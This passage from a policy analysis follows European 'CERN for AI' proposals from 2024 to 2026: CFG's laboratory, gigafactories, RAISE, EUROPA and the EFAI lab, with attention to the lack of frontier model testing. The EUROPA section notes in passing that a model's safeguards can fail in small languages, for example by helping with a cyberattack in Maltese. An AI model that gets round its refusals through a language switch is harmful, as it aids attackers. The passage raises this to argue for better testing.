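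The unit's independence was only partly worked out. Juijn and colleagues wanted to keep it apart from regulators so that companies would not be afraid to report incidents. This made sense for collecting confidential reports, but it would have separated the unit from the Commission, the only European institution with legal power to demand a model. The unit would also have had a conflict of interest, because it belonged to an organisation that trained competing models. Juijn and colleagues did not explain how RAID would get access to unreleased systems, and they gave it no budget of its own.

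Petropoulos and colleagues do not mention RAID in the 2025 blueprint. They describe boards, directors, programme panels and the engineers who would connect research with industry, but no team that would examine other developers' models. They give no reason for leaving it out, and may have lacked the space. An institution built from the blueprint alone would have an elaborate system for making its own models safe but no way to evaluate other developers' models.

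### The seat at the table

CFG subtitled the first report *The EU's seat at the table*. In October 2024, Reddel and Pataki (2024), in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, called the project the EU's best chance of getting such a seat. The idea was that Europe would gain influence over AI worldwide by building models that people could trust. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

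Juijn and colleagues worried about the image of a Europe that tries to govern a technology it has no part in creating "and therefore no understanding of". The British institute's record is evidence that careful testing is another way to gain that understanding. The institute has never trained a frontier model, yet it learned enough to find weaknesses that the developers wanted to hear about.

Juijn and colleagues argued more convincingly that regulation has limits. A foreign developer could ignore the EU market, and criminals could still use its model to attack European targets. They also noted that drafting of the AI Act began in 2020 while some of its rules would apply only from 2027. They concluded that Europe needed "a hand on the steering wheel" as well as a seat in the back. But a trustworthy European model would not remove a dangerous foreign one. Defensive tools would help against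 it, and so would a team that could examine it and warn governments what it can do, which was the work they had assigned to RAID.

Europe would then have to succeed where the companies had failed. Trying neglected approaches is a reasonable risk, and a public laboratory may be better placed than a company to take it. For CFG, Juijn and colleagues wrote that any ambitious approach could fail, and Petropoulos and colleagues would have been satisfied if about one programme in ten met its goal. But Europe would gain a say in the important decisions about AI only if one of those successes were a model that others wanted, and if it arrived before the decisions were made.

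Customers would then have to choose the European model. Petropoulos and colleagues cited a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26 per cent more likely to adopt it. The web version of the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* gives 24 per cent, for organisations that regard AI results as reliable. Neither figure shows that trust causes adoption, since organisations may also come to trust tools they already use. They also don't show that a hospital would prefer a trustworthy European model to a more capable American one. Juijn and colleagues themselves described AI as a market in which the winner takes most of the business and slightly inferior products may find almost no users. If so, trustworthiness would have to outweigh any gap in ability.

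Finally, a successful product would have to bring political influence. Juijn and colleagues expected AI to become a lever in international negotiations, and hoped that a transparent European developer would push others to become more transparent. A country with a good model of its own has more to bargain with and something to fall back on. Juijn and colleagues warned in 2024 that Europe might lose access to foreign models completely, and in June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. This is the best support for their argument, but it's a reason to have a domestic supplier rather than evidence that one would bring influence.

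Influence of this kind is different from safety credibility. A government that depended on a European model would have reason to stay on good terms with Europe, but no particular reason to believe European claims about an American model. It might even discount a critical report, because the laboratory that wrote it would profit if customers abandoned the rival product. To gain credibility as a judge of other people's models, Europe would need someone to test them well and publicly, and CFG's argument for building models does not include that step.

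### Cost, speed, location and people

The proposed institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion, which Reddel and Pataki admitted was about a third of Horizon Europe's entire seven-year budget. CFG defended the sum as comparable to the EU Chips Act, which supports semiconductor manufacturing, and said the European Parliament's research service had estimated that Europe needed €34 billion to €114 billion a year in public money for advanced digital technology. Juijn and colleagues also argued that a large investment was the cautious choice, because a small one would produce models that nobody used, and the institution could rent out its chips if the project failed.

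Their evidence for the last two points was thin. They illustrated the claim about scale with a graph of returns against investment, but labelled its numbers as purely illustrative. The chips would also be a poor fallback if the project failed, since they last four years and the project may take longer than that to fail. After the announcement of Stargate, a $100 billion plan for American data centres, Petropoulos and colleagues argued against defeatism by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with relatively few resources. This was encouraging for European researchers, but it weakened the case that Europe needed 200,000 of the most expensive chips.

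Even the Centre for Future Generations was concerned about speed. In an article for the centre, Reddel and Pataki called late infrastructure "a chronic problem within the EU" and suggested hiring someone from industry who had already built large AI clusters. The Joint Undertaking would deal with the legal delay, but EuroHPC, the main example of how quickly one can start, then struggled to recruit. The European Court of Auditors found that in 2023 EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a small administration and a shortage of specialists, while Petropoulos and colleagues attributed part of the trouble to restrictive hiring rules that it had imposed on itself. A new institution could avoid those rules, but finding 3,000 people would still be a much larger task than the one EuroHPC faced.

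Location had already been an obstacle for CLAIRE's hub. CFG offered governments more to share than CLAIRE had in 2018, when one country would have got nearly everything. Its plan included up to five computing campuses, open programmes across the continent, and dividends from commercial models under a shareholder system that would favour smaller countries. Host countries could pay extra towards their own sites. But the talent hub would still have gone to a single city, and the two reports list the qualities of a good site without naming one. Governments would have had to agree on the city, and the institution could hardly have begun to recruit until they did.

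The objection CFG took most seriously was that the project would struggle to attract talent, and Juijn and colleagues wrote that it would fail without top talent. They cited a study that put 55 per cent of top AI talent in the United States and the UK. Another source showed that 71 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe went on to work there, while more than 13 per cent left for the United States. CFG wanted to attract people with computing power, competitive pay and famous scientific leaders. The average of €500,000 per person a year looks generous for a public body, but Google DeepMind was offering its most sought-after researchers millions of dollars in shares.

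CFG's favourite precedent was the British institute, which had hired Geoffrey Irving, a well-known AI researcher, early on and then attracted others. Petropoulos and colleagues admired it as "a startup within government" and contrasted it with the EU's AI Office, which had struggled to find leading scientists. The institute is a fair precedent for hiring quickly, but its recruits joined to test the companies' newest models, often before release. CFG's laboratory would have had to recruit such people to build a competitor instead, mainly by offering its own chips and salaries.

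## 2025 to 2026: AI gigafactories and RAISE, the Commission's version of the idea

The European Commission kept the comparison with CERN but split the work between two programmes instead of building the institution that the Centre for Future Generations had designed. AI gigafactories are very large computing centres that industry will build and run with some public money. RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is a virtual institute that coordinates money, data and computing for scientists who work with AI. The Commission presents both as answers to Europe's weakness in computing and research, and gave neither the job of testing frontier models.

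### From a speech to a call for bids

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Hoos and Irgens quote her as saying there that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". She described shared sites where scientists and companies of every size could develop very large models. The Commission originally planned €20 billion in support, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, a Czech business report from November 2026.

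The AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 set the size of each gigafactory at about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as the best "AI factories" would have. AI factories are EuroHPC supercomputers with support services for start-ups and researchers. When the Commission asked who might be interested, it expected four or five answers and got 77 proposals for 60 locations, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, recalled in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

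EuroHPC's founding regulation did not allow it to support centres of this kind, so the member states amended the regulation on 16 January 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle very large models from development through to everyday use, and it limits how much the EU may pay. The reasons given in its preamble are that regions able to develop and use frontier models at scale will lead in innovation and attract the best people, and that Europe's existing machines suit mainly medium-sized models. The preamble mentions Europe's part in "setting guardrails" for AI once, as background, and does not make it a purpose of the new sites.

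EuroHPC opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. It wants up to seven gigafactories across at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). By then eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists them, and the nine that had not signed include the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria. A bid counts only if the proposed host country has promised in writing to pay its share.

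### Governments as customers

Governments will mostly be customers of the gigafactories, whereas CERN's member states own their laboratory. A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies raises the money, builds the centre and pays to run it. Public authorities contract to buy a share of its computing time, and pay for five years starting only when the centre opens. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the cost of each site at €4 billion to €5 billion or more and describes the public sector as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases make it easier for the consortium to borrow. The public contribution can be far less than the cost of the site, because the EU may spend no more than 17 per cent of what the consortium invests in computing infrastructure. The participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution.

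There are two sizes of site, and the smaller ones can have more than one partner country too:

| | Medium-sized sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips when the site opens | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

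The chip numbers are smaller than they look because EuroHPC counts in units of NVIDIA's H100, a processor that went on sale in 2022, so a site with newer and faster chips needs fewer of them to reach the minimum. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC uses as its yardstick, already has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, and a medium-sized gigafactory could open at about that size. At full size, the seven separate sites would together have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents, whereas the Centre for Future Generations had wanted 400,000 newer processors for a single institution.

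Only €1 billion of the EU's roughly €5 billion contribution is certain. It covers the first phase and can come from the EU's current long-term budget. The rest depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree, on a successor to EuroHPC, and on the sites meeting their contractual obligations. With matching national money the public total could reach €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Most of the headline €30 billion would therefore come from national governments and private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, made the same point on the day of the launch and added that the chips would still be American.

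Even the €5 billion is a ceiling. The EU would cover at most 17 per cent of a site's spending on computing infrastructure, so a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on it to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that an entire site would cost only €4 billion to €5 billion. A consortium that spent €5 billion, all of it on computing, would get at most €850 million from the EU. The rest of the EU money would go unspent unless the sites turned out larger or more expensive than EuroHPC expects.

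Public authorities will buy three layers of service, as defined by EuroHPC: direct access to the hardware, a managed platform for developing models, and ready-made AI services for users without their own specialists. In the first contracts, medium-sized sites must give half of the publicly purchased time to the first two layers combined and half to the third, while large sites must give 60 per cent to the first two. Public work will share the machines with commercial customers' work. If a government needs a very large block of processors at once, for example to train a model, the consortium must try to provide it "on a best-efforts basis".

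The sites must be under European control. The consortium's leader has to be a company or public body controlled from within the EU, staff in the EU have to run the core systems, and the centre's data must be beyond the legal reach of foreign governments. Large commercial tenants, including American cloud companies, are exempt from some of these conditions in the part of the centre they run. EuroHPC accepts this because such tenants would bring in revenue early, but the centre must still screen the tenants' users.

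The equipment creates a deeper dependence on American companies. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get chips, and linked them to the recent trade agreement between the EU and the United States, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bidders must plan to run European software within four years of opening, but EuroHPC only encourages them to add European chips. It also asks them how they would deal with export controls, which is sensible after the American restrictions on foreign users in June 2026.

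### Deadlines that keep moving

The call page lists two dates because large and medium-sized sites now have different deadlines. Both deadlines were originally 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC moved them to 3 December because nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium-sized sites only, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their national budget procedures. It kept 3 December for the large sites and told everyone who had already started a bid to re-enter it through a new link (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). At the end of November El Derecho reported that the large sites had until 30 December, to give bidders time to prepare.

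Companies often submit large tenders on the last day, so an absence of bids three weeks before a deadline is not alarming in itself. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" in an interview in Lisbon, but said member states had asked for the extra time to organise their financing and contracts. The projects cost billions and require several countries and companies to work together. She hoped to see them start within a year. ECO pointed out that the Commission had at one stage aimed to choose the winners by the end of 2025.

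The competition has serious bidders. Spain's consortium brings together the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, and Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. In Czechia, the broadcasting company České Radiokomunikace wants a gigafactory near Prague. It is already building the data centre and, according to e15, will run it even if it loses the competition. In such a case, the public would be buying a share of a data centre that would exist anyway. That may still be worthwhile for the researchers who get computing time, but it would not add a European centre.

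The Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays unnamed sources of the Reporter portal, is more pessimistic. Three participants in the application process say industry interest has turned into doubt about the business model. They say very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and that because the €4 billion is uncertain, private investors carry the risk of a budget that politicians have not settled. They also complain that the public share, nominally up to 34 per cent, covers only the chips. The tender's term, "computing infrastructure", may be a little wider, but it excludes buildings, utilities and running costs, so they are right that governments would pay well under a third of the full cost.

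They object to a rule that divides computing equally between training models and using them, when actual demand is closer to 30 and 70 per cent. This complaint seems overstated, because the rule applies only to the time that public authorities buy at medium-sized sites, and the authorities can vary the split. The doubt about whether gigafactories will find enough customers is harder to dismiss. The EU is proposing seven, and a gigafactory without customers goes bankrupt, whereas a public laboratory like CERN does not need them.

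If EuroHPC chooses the winners in 2027, as it still intends, they will have up to 18 months to open their sites, so most would not start before the second half of 2028. The second phase would follow within a year of the money arriving. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

### What the rules provide for safety work

Neither the amended regulation nor the tender's chapters on scope, budget, eligibility and quality scoring reserve computing time for safety research or model testing. They do not require gigafactories to take part in such work, and they do not mention the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

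Some passages come close, such as the requirement that the ready-made services in the third layer include what EuroHPC calls "trust" services. Examples are filters that keep a model's answers within safe limits and tools for checking that a system complies with the AI Act. These help a town council or small firm use somebody else's model responsibly. But they can't be used to find out whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, because the supplier of the tool has no unrestricted version of the model and no reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

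"Trustworthiness" also appears among the scoring criteria, under quality of service, where it means that European staff run the core systems, that the centre is secure against hackers and foreign governments, and that it screens its users. This criterion is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, and the technical score makes up 40 per cent of the first-round total, so it can earn a bidder at most 6 points in 100. Financial strength can earn up to 40, which is a reasonable weighting for a commercial data centre.

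The screening is about who the customers are. EuroHPC wants to keep out users from countries that could threaten the EU's interests, and a committee of the Commission and the paying governments must approve sensitive contracts with foreign entities. These chapters do not require a consortium to check what its customers are training, although the AI Act still applies to the models those customers release in Europe. The regulation also lets EuroHPC give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, and the Commission has since held a competition for one such project. The article on free computing time requires the winners to make their models widely available, but not to test them for dangerous capabilities first.

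A testing body could still use a gigafactory. Public bodies get free access to the EU's share of the computing time, and EuroHPC's governing board can write special access rules for projects that are strategic for the EU or "related to security". The board could therefore grant the AI Office or a national institute computing time for evaluations without a change in the law. It doesn't have to, however, and a tester that needed processors in the week when a developer offered a new model would be competing with paying customers. The regulation guarantees reserved capacity and priority in the queue only to EU-funded research and innovation projects, so a testing team would do best to present its work as one of these.

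Some of the tender's security rules would suit testing well. A developer that lends out an unreleased model will want to know who can access the machine it runs on, and the tender requires strict control of administrators, strong physical security and extra safeguards for sensitive work. It does not require the sites to handle classified information, which limits their use for tests that depend most on the security services, such as tests for biological weapons. The British institute routinely works with classified material, and a European counterpart would need its own secure facility to do so.

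A testing body at a gigafactory would lack the staff to design evaluations. The operators will employ engineers, sales staff and advisers to help customers, but the call does not require a team of scientists who could do this work.

### RAISE

RAISE was the Commission's response to its scientific advisers, who had asked in 2024 for a distributed institute for AI in science. The Commission announced it in its strategy for AI in science in October 2025 and started a pilot in Copenhagen the next month, with €107 million from Horizon Europe. The British testing institute spends about that much in a year and a half, and RAISE has to spread it across all of European science.

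RAISE is a virtual institute with no building, machines or permanent research staff of its own. It links existing laboratories and gives them grants. Its pilot money pays for networks of research groups and for doctoral training, with the aim of attracting scientists to Europe and keeping them there. RAISE is also meant to help researchers find and share data. For computing, the Commission set aside a further €600 million from Horizon Europe, part of which is to give scientists, including some of those RAISE brings together, access to the gigafactories.

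This is close to what Nicole Grobert's panel recommended. Hoos worried that the Commission would merely rename existing programmes under that plan, and the same worry applies here. In 2026 he and Irgens described the Commission's work on AI for science as "largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls", to be spread over the next few years. The criticism is partly fair, because the €107 million came from an existing fund, but the coordination is new.

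RAISE may well improve European research on AI, including safety research if grant-holders choose to do it. It cannot examine a frontier model, because it has no laboratory to receive one from a developer and no staff to evaluate it. Scientists in its networks currently have other employers and projects, though they might one day advise the AI Office or work for a European testing body.

### Does either deserve the name?

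Hoos and Irgens argued in February 2026 that the Commission had taken over a popular idea and changed its meaning. They wrote that "there is no 'CERN for AI'" in any of the Commission's initiatives. The Council had just amended EuroHPC's rules, and the call for bids was still five months away. Their six attributes of CERN can be used to check this claim against what the Commission has done since.

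They are clearly right on the first point, that neither project has a founding treaty. The gigafactories are based on an EU regulation and on contracts that last six and a half years. RAISE is based on a strategy paper and a research programme that ends in 2027.

The gigafactories are almost the opposite of CERN on independence and purely public funding, because industry leads them and supplies most of the money. Public bodies have a say over ownership, strategic purpose and some foreign customers, but the consortium otherwise manages itself. RAISE runs on public money but depends on the Commission.

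When EuroHPC's governing board selects gigafactories, the Commission has half of the votes and the member states share the other half. A decision needs the agreement of the Commission and at least 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of their population. On matters that concern a single site, each state's voting share depends on how much money it contributes. Scientists sit with industry on an advisory board. On CERN's Council, by contrast, member states have equal votes and send scientific delegates.

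The funding is large but not stable, because four-fifths of the EU's part depends on a budget that does not exist yet, according to the tender. The gigafactories do best on physical concentration, since each would put more computing in one place than Europe has ever had. But there may be seven of them, and they would have equipment without resident scientists, which is only part of what Hoos and Irgens meant. RAISE has people in many places and no equipment.

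The last attribute is the benefit to every member. Researchers from anywhere in the EU can apply for the EU's share of gigafactory time, including those from the nine countries that have not joined the purchase, and RAISE's doctoral networks are designed to move people around. The Commission can claim a real but partial resemblance here. However, remote access to a computer does not bring researchers together in person, which was much of the point for CAIRNE.

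The Commission uses the phrase "akin to a CERN for AI" to mean pooling money for equipment that is too expensive for most users to buy alone. It has never claimed to be copying CERN's constitution. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, since CERN is mainly a shared machine that outsiders come to use. Virkkunen's case for the gigafactories does not rest on it, however. In w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*, she calls large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe" and the sites "key to our technological sovereignty". Her argument is about whether Europe will have enough computing under its own control, so the right comparison is with a power station or a railway.

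That defence works only if one accepts the narrower purpose. CERN's members decide together what to investigate, and the machine is run for that research. The gigafactories have no research programme. Their customers will decide how to use the computing time, and if most of them want to run American models for European offices, the sites will mostly be used for that.

The two sides have more in common than their quarrel suggests. Hoos and Irgens also base their case on sovereignty, warning that Europe has become a "technological vassal" of American companies, and their article includes no proposal for a body to test those companies' models. They want "a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries" to build a proper research centre without waiting for the Commission. A coalition of that kind formed in Paris ten months later and expects to use public computing.

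### Switzerland outside the room

Switzerland has an equal vote at CERN, but its position in the Commission's version is much weaker. The regulation allows gigafactories only in EU member states, so Geneva could not host one. The tender is open to firms from countries associated with the EU's research programmes and from most other wealthy countries, so a Swiss company could join a consortium, but it could not lead the consortium or operate the site.

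The EU's share of gigafactory computing time is open to users from countries associated with Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility. Switzerland signed an agreement in November 2025 that associates it with the first two. Both programmes end in 2027, but the first gigafactory will probably not open until 2028. The article on joining a consortium also covers later EU programmes, while the one on computing time names only the current three. Unless the EU updates the wording and Switzerland joins the successor programmes, Swiss researchers could lose their access before the first gigafactory opens.

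An associated country can also apply to join EuroHPC, and members that do not host a gigafactory may still buy computing time at one. Even as a member, Switzerland would have no say in which sites EuroHPC chooses or how it allocates the EU's computing time, because the amended rules reserve those votes for the Commission and EU member states.

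## 2026: a frontier model competition and a seven-country laboratory

Neither the gigafactories nor RAISE will employ a team that could build a frontier model. In 2026 the Commission asked experts how Europe could get such models and awarded free supercomputer time to a consortium that promised to train one. At the end of the year, seven governments announced a laboratory of their own.

### Advice from a hundred experts

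The European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025, as part of its Apply AI Strategy, and launched it the next month at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. It began as a programme of meetings and funding calls with no dedicated organisation. According to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the initiative aims to improve the EU's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in "trustworthy frontier AI".

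The AI Office set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to work out what the programme should do. It wanted senior people from European AI developers, investors and industry, along with other specialists, and scheduled the first meeting, a four-and-a-half-hour online session, for 23 April 2026. Participants could also send written statements. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers of the findings can't tell whether a piece of advice came from a company that would profit from it.

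On 15 July, the AI Office published a report on the views of more than 100 experts, which the European Commission summarises in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe, and most of their advice was about markets. They argued that private investment drives frontier AI everywhere, so Europe should first remove whatever discourages it. Their top priority was computing and the energy to run it, followed by capital for growing companies, clearer law on training data, and ways to attract and keep talent. Only some also wanted public money for a few high-risk projects. In 2023, by contrast, CLAIRE and euRobotics had asked governments for €100 billion and left the market for later.

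The experts said that models behind the frontier are "an imperfect substitute" for the best ones, which mostly come from overseas. They concluded that the EU must be able to obtain frontier models, choose between them and control how it uses them. They advised the Commission to identify Europe's sources of leverage, such as its market size, regulation and industrial base, and to team up with trusted partners in a similar position. One such partnership followed that autumn, when Canadian researchers and start-ups gained access to JUPITER and the EU's other supercomputers. However, Loupia (2026) notes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe and Canada together still don't match the computing centres being built in the United States.

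"Access" in this advice means the access a customer such as a ministry or carmaker needs, which is to the finished product, with its safeguards on, for as long as the customer pays. Testers need an unrestricted version, ideally weeks before the product is finished. European officials could use the same leverage to ask for both, but they may have to choose. After the temporary American restrictions of June 2026, a negotiator would understandably put customer access first, and a company could cite that priority as a reason to refuse access for testers.

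The report's title mentions security, but the Commission's summary of it contains no advice on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The experts observed that in about three years models had gone from struggling with basic tasks to nearing the limits of what current tests can measure. They concluded that Europe needs more computing, as one would expect from a forum with that membership and a brief to improve competitiveness, whereas someone worried about safety would conclude that it needs better tests. The AI Office says the report is incomplete and isn't the Commission's official position, but has promised to rank the recommendations and work with others to carry them out.

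According to the OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, the initiative aligns approaches to safety and evaluation and builds safety testing into the development of advanced models. This is weak evidence that such work is under way, because an OECD analyst wrote the entry and neither the Commission's call for experts nor its summary of their findings describes any. The entry is also about models that European developers would build and test themselves.

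The Forum also put the AI Office in an awkward position. The experts' advice on helping European developers came out 18 days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers, including European ones. An American company that disliked a finding from the AI Office could point out that the office was also trying to create competitors for it. The British institute also sits in a government department that promotes AI, but it has no power to fine anyone.

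### EUROPA and 2.5 per cent of the supercomputers

The Commission opened its Frontier AI Grand Challenge on the day it invited experts to the Forum. The challenge offered one consortium a large block of time on EuroHPC's supercomputers to train an open model of frontier size. The Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA on 19 June 2026, according to *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter article from AI Central. Domyn, which started in Milan in 2016 as iGenius, leads the consortium. It sells AI systems to banks, governments and defence customers, and its investors include G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi.

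The rules asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters, or weights, and EUROPA is to cover all 24 official EU languages. It will use a "mixture of experts" design, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model by dividing the parameters into specialised groups and activating only some of them for each request. AI Central notes that 400 billion parameters is in the same order of magnitude as the leading American and Chinese systems, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion in December 2024, and size alone doesn't make a model capable.

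The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. AI Central cites an unnamed source for the claim that no European AI project has ever received a larger allocation. It adds that no private European company has matched that much computing, but its own figures contradict this. The same article reports that Mistral, the French AI company, raised $830 million in February 2026 for a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia processors. EuroHPC would need about 550,000 such processors, some 23 times as many as JUPITER has, for 2.5 per cent of its capacity to equal that. The Commission's chosen frontier project will therefore probably have much less computing than Mistral has already financed.

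Picking one winner also leaves the Commission with no fallback if the consortium fails. AI Central attributes the choice to the idea that training a frontier model requires a minimum concentration of resources, which several small awards would never reach. That reasoning is sound, but it is as good a reason to enlarge the prize as to pick one winner.

EUROPA matters more for safety than its sponsors suggested. The EuroHPC regulation lacks safety conditions, but the competition's rules partly make up for this by requiring applicants to commit to complying with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds, even if it publishes the weights.

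A rough calculation suggests that EUROPA could reach the threshold. An H100 processor performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and EuroHPC counts 2.5 per cent of JUPITER as equal to about 600 H100s. At half their top speed, these would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just under the threshold, before counting EUROPA's share of EuroHPC's other machines. The consortium won't spend its whole allocation on one training run, because experiments and failed attempts will use much of it, but its final model could still fall under the stricter rules. In that case, Domyn and its partners would need people who know how to test a large model.

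AI Central notes that test questions and attempts to break safeguards are much less developed for small languages than for English, so a model with good average scores may fail in its weakest languages without anyone noticing. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help with a cyberattack in English but agree in Maltese. Testers who could find such failures across 24 languages would have a skill that American developers might want. The competition does not ask EUROPA to test other developers' models, and nothing in AI Central's account suggests that the consortium plans to.

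According to AI Central, Henna Virkkunen said EUROPA is meant to show that a model can reach the frontier while complying with the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations made the same argument about trustworthy products in 2024, but EUROPA would cost a small fraction of what the Centre proposed. If the model succeeds, developers will find it harder to claim that European rules make good AI impossible.

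### A manifesto from Bologna

While the Commission was using programmes and competitions, a group of scientists again asked for a single institution. They met at the University of Bologna at the invitation of the physicists Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Pierluigi Contucci, and called for a European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence. Signatories of their manifesto included Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, the mathematician Cédric Villani, Marc Mézard of Bocconi University and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute. Tremolada's *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* describes LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, so the manifesto dates from before he left the company at the end of 2025.

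The centre would be public, independent and compact. The signatories wanted a strong scientific core that worked on theory as much as applications, shared computing that outsiders could use, and collaboration with companies under transparent rules. They also emphasised hiring very good people. The ELLIS signatories asked for something similar in 2018, but with several sites. Schölkopf, who helped found ELLIS, evidently didn't object to a single centre by then.

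Tremolada describes the manifesto as one of many calls for a CERN for AI and thinks earlier attempts failed because they had no headquarters, common budget or unified governance. He ends by asking who will pay and which governments would give up some control over their own science. His account of the manifesto answers neither question, so it gives a finance minister less to consider than CLAIRE's plan, which included a cost figure.

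He also reports no safety aim. The goals he describes are to keep researchers in Europe and turn their results into industrial products. The emphasis on theory could help safety research in the long run, because nobody yet has a good account of why large models behave as they do. But a centre of theorists would not be equipped to examine a new model in the weeks before its release. The manifesto's main legacy so far may be the people involved in it, since Schölkopf later joined the committee that advises the seven-country laboratory.

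### From Berlin to Paris

The idea of a laboratory came out of the same Berlin summit at which the Commission launched its Frontier AI Initiative. According to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, the participants wanted Europe to lead in frontier AI through collaboration between governments and companies. To do this, France, Germany and the Commission planned a non-profit laboratory, which they also called the European Frontier AI Initiative.

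CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* quotes the announcement, in which the founders promised the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", with competitive salaries, scientific freedom and efficient computing. They wanted models that would be more capable, "more reliable", closer to European values and better at complementing human skills. The laboratory would hand over each project once it was mature enough for private capital.

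CFG welcomed most of this. It thought a non-profit would be free of the commercial pressure to release models quickly, and that the laboratory could do the security-sensitive research that RAISE and the gigafactories are not set up for. But it wanted the founders to narrow the mission to interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), robustness and keeping people in control. It also asked for strong protection against spies and a governing body that did not need consensus. These changes would have made the laboratory useful for safety research, although CFG justified them mainly by arguing that reliable systems would win customers.

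The founders planned to launch the laboratory in the first quarter of 2026 but missed that deadline. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) gave the launch date as late March in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. Three weeks later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported from an internal document, in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, that the funding, location and leadership were undecided. The planners had a list of possible "research bets": reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; agents; AI for machines such as robots; and world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change.

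The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is almost certainly the same project under a new name. France, Germany and the Commission again back it, it is also a non-profit, and world models again feature prominently in its plans. It appeared eight months after the date Bertuzzi had reported, with five more countries.

### How EFAI would work

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the EFAI laboratory at a summit at the Élysée on 2 December 2026. French president Emmanuel Macron and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten chaired the summit. In Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founders say that the laboratory will take on projects that pay off too slowly for venture capital and need more computing and engineering than a university has. In 2017, Gary Marcus made nearly the same case for a CERN for AI.

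The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of it over five years. The founders name only two of them, the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* credits those two companies with the full €800 million, but the French release lists them as part of a larger group. Some of the contribution will be processor time and help from engineers instead of cash. According to Libnanews, the founders have not disclosed how much each company is giving or how much cash the laboratory will receive.

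Even if the whole billion were cash, EFAI would have about €200 million a year, whereas the Centre for Future Generations had wanted about €10.5 billion a year for its laboratory. The seven governments also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, which may come on top of the billion. That is about what 11,400 processors could supply by running continuously. The governments have not made a firm commitment. Super Express describes them as still analysing the possibility, and Libnanews adds that nobody has said which countries or machines would provide the hours. Libnanews also points out that the largest experiments need many processors running together in one place, so the value of the hours depends on how the machines can be grouped.

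Two legal entities will run the project. The governments are setting up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU body that several states can use to own and operate something together. The EDIC will pool computing time from the member countries and from EU-level machines. Each country must complete its national procedures to join, and the Commission has promised to speed up approval of the consortium and of the matching EU computing time. Other EU countries can join later.

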